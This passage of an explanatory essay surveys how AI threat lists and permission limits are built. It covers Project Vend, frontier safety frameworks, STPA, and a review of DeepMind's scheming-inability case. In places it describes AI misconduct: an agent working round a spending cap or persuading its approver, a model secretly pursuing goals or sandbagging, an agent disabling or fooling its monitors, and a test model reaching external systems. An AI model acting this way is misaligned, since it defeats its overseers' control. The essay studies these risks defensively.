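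The owner can tighten this bound by changing one number. The owner doesn't need to foresee which trick a dishonest customer will use, because every trick has to end in a refund. The owner could also limit the agent's replies to 40 approved messages, so that it couldn't insult customers or make promises the shop would have to keep. A reviewer could read all 40 in a few minutes.

Project Vend gives this argument some support. Claudius had no payment interface, so nobody could get it to buy from a supplier without a human agreeing. The reporters got all its stock, but the loss was small because a vending machine doesn't hold much. Required procedures also improved the business more reliably than an AI boss did.

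The onion contract shows how an agent can get around a spending limit without breaking it. The contract covered 400 pounds of onions at $0.65 a pound, or $260. If the market price rose, the shop would owe the difference, which would be $260 at $1.30 a pound and $1,040 at $3.25. There was no limit on how much the shop could owe, and Claudius could negotiate the contract by sending messages, without access to a bank account. US law bans this contract, but other harmful commitments are legal.

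A tool can also do more than its name suggests. Each web search, for example, sends text to another company's computers, so an agent that can also read customer records can put a customer's name and address into a search. To prevent this, the owner would have to remove one of the two tools or limit the agent to approved searches.

Human approval is a weaker limit than a fixed cap. The person approving a purchase may be busy and may know only what the agent has written about it, so an agent that is good at persuading people can try to talk that person into approving. It can't get past a $2,000 spending cap this way unless it can talk to someone with permission to change the cap.

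Permission limits can therefore make an agent narrow enough when the harm has to pass through a tool whose effects people understand, such as one that issues refunds or deletes files. They do much less to prevent harms that pass through free text, or through code that somebody later runs elsewhere. They also work only while the owner keeps them in place, and each limit the owner removes makes the agent more useful. With 40 fixed replies, a fixed stock list and no special orders, Claudius would have been much easier to bound, but it could have done little more than an ordinary vending machine.

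## Reviews of developers' threat lists

A shop owner can cap what an agent may refund, but a company that sells a general-purpose model can't foresee every job customers will give the model. The leading developers instead publish safety frameworks that cover a few severe threats.

### How developers choose what to cover

The industry's reasons for covering only selected risks appear in the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum's members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It considers frameworks especially valuable for risks with four features:

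- The model adds to the danger, compared with existing tools such as search engines.
- The harm could be severe and widespread, such as tens of billions of dollars of damage.
- There is a credible pathway to the harm, even if it is unlikely.
- The harm could happen almost at once, or be impossible to reverse.

Such harms leave little time to react, so the Forum thinks they justify special measures such as pausing development. Companies handle other risks through their ordinary policies. The Forum adds that governments generally agree about the extreme risks, while views of other harms from AI may vary by culture.

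A threat model that covers only some harms can still be complete for those harms. But requiring a credible pathway makes gaps more likely, because it leaves out harms whose pathways nobody has thought of. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI also requires a risk to be measurable. It puts less understood dangers, such as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, in a separate group for research.

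These rules make sense for a company that has to design tests, since it can't test for a danger it can't describe. They also mean the lists consist mostly of dangers people already understand fairly well.

Companies' lists are much alike. Most cover cyberattacks, autonomous AI behaviour, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A minority add harms such as large-scale unlawful discrimination. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts risks by impact into five groups, one of which contains social and structural harms that accumulate over time. The Forum's preference for sudden or irreversible harms would leave out many of these.

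### Capabilities or outcomes

A framework can start from a model's capabilities or from what the company wants to prevent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts from capabilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, starts from categories of risk but still grades models by their capabilities. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April 2026, starts from catastrophic outcomes.

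| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework | Meta's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from | capabilities | categories of risk | outcomes |
| Covers | biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation, loss of control | cybersecurity, chemical and biological, loss of control |
| Which risks qualify | those that meet five criteria | "foreseeable and material" risks of severe harm | those that meet four criteria |

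Meta lists eight outcomes and describes twelve scenarios that could lead to them. For each scenario, it names abilities that a model would need and tests for them. It starts with outcomes because the ones people want to prevent, such as mass casualties, change less over time than the abilities of any particular model.

Meta's list depends on routes more than this suggests. An outcome qualifies only if Meta can identify a causal pathway to it and simulate part of that pathway. Some outcomes also name a route. One is mass casualties or major financial loss through the automated discovery and use of unknown software flaws. That entry wouldn't cover a model that caused the same financial loss by giving thousands of investors the same bad advice.

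The tests narrow the list further. For its first two cybersecurity outcomes, Meta starts with simple hacking puzzles and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% of the puzzles in every category, Meta rates it "moderate or lower" and doesn't require more realistic tests. But Meta also lists personalised phishing (tricking people with fake messages) among the abilities that could contribute to the first outcome, and a persuasive model that was bad at puzzles would still be rated "moderate or lower" at this stage.

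None of these developers claims that its list is complete. Meta writes in a footnote that it "cannot claim to have anticipated all potential threat scenarios". OpenAI limits itself to foreseeable risks and describes its four categories as current. In the version of its policy in force in 2025, Anthropic committed to showing that it had mapped the "most likely and consequential" threat models.

Meta has a rule for dangers missing from its list. A model can receive the highest risk rating if it introduces new catastrophic risks that Meta can't adequately describe or bound, and Meta must then reduce the risk before continuing. This is more useful than an entry for "anything else" because it requires the company to act, but somebody has to notice the new risk first.

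### What an outside evaluation found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses how much twelve of these frameworks commit companies to do. It scores them against 65 criteria, which it adapts from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% if it meets the highest standard.

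| Part of risk management | Median | Highest score | Best score on each criterion, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The last column shows what a company could score by copying the best existing commitment on every criterion. Most companies could therefore score much higher without devising new commitments.

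But copying would hardly help with unknown risks, because nine of the twelve companies scored 0% on commitments to identify them before release, and the others scored at most 10%. Amazon and G42 suggested that their testers might come across new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for emerging ones. No company committed to open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for any kind of harm instead of checking a list.

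Developers scored somewhat better on spotting new risks after release. Meta and Cohere each got 50% for their processes, and Meta got 75% for its plans to add what it learned to its threat models. Most of the others again scored 10% or less.

Developers can commit to looking for unknown risks, as OpenAI once did. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set up a dedicated team effort to find new categories of risk and called its existing categories "almost certainly not exhaustive". Stelling and colleagues found no such commitment in the later version.

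The evaluation covers written promises, so a company with a low score may still be looking for unlisted threats. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red-teaming in 2022 but got no credit for it because the practice wasn't in its framework. A high score would be weak evidence that a list is complete, since a company could hold a workshop every month and miss the same route each time. The scoring also involved judgement, and the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped G42 write its framework.

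Several of the documents have changed since the evaluation. It assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, and an earlier edition of Meta's framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework. The scores therefore describe the documents as they stood in 2025, not the current texts.

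The law now requires more than most companies had promised. Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, signatories must assess the four categories of risk in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. They must also list other risks that their model might pose and decide which of those are systemic, meaning large enough to affect society as a whole. They don't have to show that they have found every risk.

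Requiring that would be hard because nobody has an established method for doing it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists systematically identifying events with no historical precedent as an unsolved problem, partly because databases of past incidents aren't representative.

### Starting from losses

Safety engineers in other industries have methods for finding hazards before the first accident. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize AI researchers for borrowing the safety case from these industries without enough of the supporting work. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that uneventful test flights are only part of the evidence. They want AI developers to look for hazards from the start of a project until the system is retired.

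One method for this is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. Many older methods start with the parts of a system and ask how each could break. STPA starts with the losses people want to avoid, and it can find dangers that arise when every part works as designed. It has four stages, which we can follow for a robot that roams a grocery store and has a stop button for the staff:

1. Analysts list the losses, such as an injured customer, and the hazards that could lead to them. One hazard is that the robot is moving towards a person, and another is that it is blocking an exit.
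2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back. The staff control the robot through the button, and a light on the robot tells them whether it has stopped.
3. They take each control action in the diagram and ask how it could be unsafe.
4. They look for causes. An employee might fail to press the button because a display hides it, or because the light is wrong.

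The third stage always uses the same four questions. Here are possible answers for the stop button:

| Question | Unsafe case |
|---|---|
| What if nobody takes the action? | The robot keeps rolling towards a toddler |
| What if taking it causes a hazard? | The robot stops in front of a fire exit during a fire |
| What if it comes at the wrong time? | An employee presses the button after the robot has hit someone |
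| What if it lasts too long or not long enough? | The robot starts again while the toddler is still in front of it |

Someone listing ways for the robot to fail might not have thought of the fire exit, because the button and the brakes both worked.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, started from an existing safety case sketch and applied STPA to an AI agent that helps with research inside an AI company and might try to leak confidential code. The unsafe actions Mylius derived include a team shutting the agent down too late, a memory reset that doesn't fully work, and a human auditor declaring malicious work trustworthy. All of these involve the people and software around the model, so a test of the model alone could easily miss them.

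Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that "may be missed" by less structured methods. This modest claim doesn't establish how many entries were missing from any developer's list. To find out, two similar teams could analyse the same system, one with STPA and one without, and compare their results. There is some evidence from outside AI that the method is worth the effort. Two Google engineers applied it part-time for five months to the reliability of the company's services and found defects whose repair would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

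The method systematically covers only what its diagram shows. If the diagram contains 24 control actions, the third stage has 96 questions, and a small team can work through all of them. But a diagram of Layzell's circuit would have shown no aerial, so no question would have led anyone to the radio signals.

The list of losses can have gaps too. Mylius's example lists six losses to the AI company, including lost code, lost productivity and damage to its reputation. Mylius notes that a full analysis may consider other people's losses. But if the analysts leave out injuries to the public, they could answer all 96 questions perfectly and still miss them.

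### A second team's list

Outsiders can also look for gaps by making their own list. Barrett and colleagues (2026) did this in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, which examines Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. DeepMind argued that the model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and to understand its own situation well enough. DeepMind's tests suggested that it lacked both abilities.

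Six reviewers spent about a day a week on DeepMind's argument for three months. Each first read it alone and noted concerns. The team then built its own model of the system, brainstormed routes to severe harm, and worked out four of them in detail. It also searched for counterexamples to DeepMind's premises and wrote three arguments for the opposite conclusion. DeepMind hadn't published a full analysis of routes, so the reviewers could compare their own only with the published argument.

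The reviewers found gaps at two levels. DeepMind's wider safety framework deals with misuse, AI research and misalignment, but it leaves out combinations of these, such as a person misusing a misaligned model, and harm from plain mistakes, which DeepMind discusses elsewhere. The reviewers also concluded that DeepMind hadn't established its premise about stealth. This second gap matters more for completeness, because any route that needs no stealth would bypass the tests.

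The reviewers' main evidence is that ordinary employees have caused enormous damage without hiding anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. Their other example, a 2012 software error at the trading firm Knight Capital, is weaker because the loss of more than $460 million falls short of their own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

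Both cases were accidents, so they don't show that an agent could reliably cause such damage on purpose. DeepMind could claim only that an agent needs stealth to cause severe harm reliably. But an agent may not need a reliable method if one lucky attempt is enough.

Barrett and colleagues praise DeepMind for publishing a clear argument and say that its gaps reflect the state of the field. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the argument to decide whether to release the model or had meant it only as research. They judged it by the stricter standard for a release decision.

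The reviewers recommend that outsiders make their own list before they read the developer's, so that it doesn't influence them. Two independent lists also allow a rough estimate of how many routes both missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish. Suppose a developer lists 20 routes, reviewers list 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The reviewers found half of the developer's routes, so they probably found about half of all routes, which would put the total at about 30. The two lists together contain 25 different routes, which leaves about five that neither team found.

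The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to think of the same things, as people with similar training often do. It also can't account for routes that no human team would think of. For example, two teams of medieval householders could have listed all the same ways to cool a house, and neither would have included an air conditioner.

### Listing harms or barriers instead of routes

If people can't list every route, they could try listing the harms they want to prevent, much as Maskin and Tirole's contracts deal with results instead of events. A list of harms is much shorter than a list of routes, and it doesn't need updating when somebody finds a new route to a harm already on it.

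A threat list fails if it leaves out a harm. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths from a single incident. A chatbot that contributed to 100 deaths in 100 separate conversations wouldn't meet that threshold, although the wording doesn't strictly exclude them. Meta's criteria leave out harms that develop gradually or that people can partly repair. Meta says it handles those through other processes.

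Naming a harm also doesn't prevent it. Many of the disasters in these frameworks would come without enough warning for people to escape, which is one of the Forum's reasons for including them. Developers therefore still have to block routes in advance, which requires knowing something about where the routes go.

Defenders may not need to know much about an attacker's possible routes if all of them pass through the same few places. Suppose the police want to stop a stolen lorry from leaving an island that has thousands of roads but only two bridges. They can guard the bridges and ignore the roads. The plan fails if the island also has a ferry, or if the driver bribes a guard.

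Meta defines loss of control as people no longer being able to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI. It considers many of the resulting harms impossible to foresee, so instead of listing them it lists two barriers, people's ability to evaluate a system before deployment and their ability to monitor it afterwards. Meta's reason is that "many" routes to loss of control have to get past the same few barriers, but the list would be complete only if every route had to. Meta is still studying two further barriers, human oversight and containment, so the two it lists now may not block every route.

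A barrier works best when it rests on known mechanics. Meta and OpenAI both point out that knowledge isn't enough to build a nuclear weapon, because the materials are so hard to get. That barrier doesn't depend on how well a model answers questions, and neither do the refund cap and the seL4 kernel.

Containment of a capable agent is harder to check. Although OpenAI's framework already listed a model's evasion of its developer's controls as a risk by August 2026, eWeek reported that month that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during internal tests. The company was tightening its network and permission restrictions, according to the report.

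Monitoring has a similar problem. Meta describes two ways it could fail. An AI could disable its monitors, or it could learn to behave in ways they don't notice. Each of these broad categories includes many specific methods. If people monitor an agent by reading what it writes, a complete list of weaknesses would have to include every way a smarter writer could mislead them.
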